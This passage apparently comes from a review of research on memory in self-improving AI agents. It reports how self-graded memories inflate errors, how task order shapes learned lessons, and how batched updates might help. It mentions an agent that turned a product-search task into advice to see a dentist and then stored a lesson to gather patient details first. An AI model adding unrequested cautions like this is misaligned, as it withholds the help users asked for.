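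Reusing these memories can lead the agent to store more wrong ones. In a simple model that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, the agent's error rate rises with the share of its trusted memories that are wrong. Suppose the agent starts with an error rate of 40% and approves 40% of its wrong attempts and 90% of its right ones. About 23% of its approved memories will be wrong at first. If each percentage point of wrong memories raises the error rate by 0.38 points, roughly the effect they measured in an agent that writes database queries, the share of wrong memories settles at about 33% and the error rate at about 53%.

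Asking another model to regrade the memories helped little, because its mistakes overlapped with the original ones. The correlation between the stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, and to 0.81 when a checker looked up outside evidence. In the database test, memory with inflated scores was still better than none. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% when the system lowered the scores of suspect memories.

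### The order of tasks

If each lesson affects how the agent handles the next task, the order of tasks can change everything it learns afterwards. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using GPT-5-mini on 812 web-browsing tasks. With the tasks in their usual order, which tends to go from easier to harder, the memory system ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, agents with ReasoningBank did 4.5 percentage points worse than agents without memory.

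Memory also made results less repeatable. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, the variation between identical runs increased in 17 of 24 cases. Chance events early in a run affected which lessons the agent stored, and those lessons affected later attempts.

In one example, a map website failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over a sphere and ignores roads. This occasionally produced a correct answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson and used it in later tasks. The earlier the formula entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it. Unlike a recency effect, this order effect favours early outcomes.

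The map example also looks like a lucky success that spread, an effect Nakayashiki's experiment did not find. A likely reason is that Nakayashiki's models could see that the worse tool usually did badly, while the web agent had no such record for its formula.

Some lessons were wrong because the agent misunderstood why it had failed. In one task, it was supposed to find a product in an online shop that could relieve teeth grinding, but it recommended seeing a dentist. It then wrote a lesson to gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance. When Ye and colleagues gave the lesson writer the scoring rules, the website's error messages and clearer instructions, the success rate in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the 54.8% without memory.

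Other studies find that memory usually helps. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), most of the methods tested beat an agent without memory across three benchmarks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which uses memory to predict an agent's next steps, found that the best memory setting beat having no memory in every task order. Task order still changed accuracy by up to 4.4 points with memory and at most 1.6 without it. The shuffled order gave the best result on the benchmark most sensitive to order, so shuffling is not always harmful.

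A harness can also collect more evidence before it changes the memory. The system in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) updates its lessons after each block of 20 tasks. A model that reads 20 results together is more likely to notice that one failure was an exception. Nakayashiki's method could test this by putting a chance failure in some blocks and a real breakdown in others.
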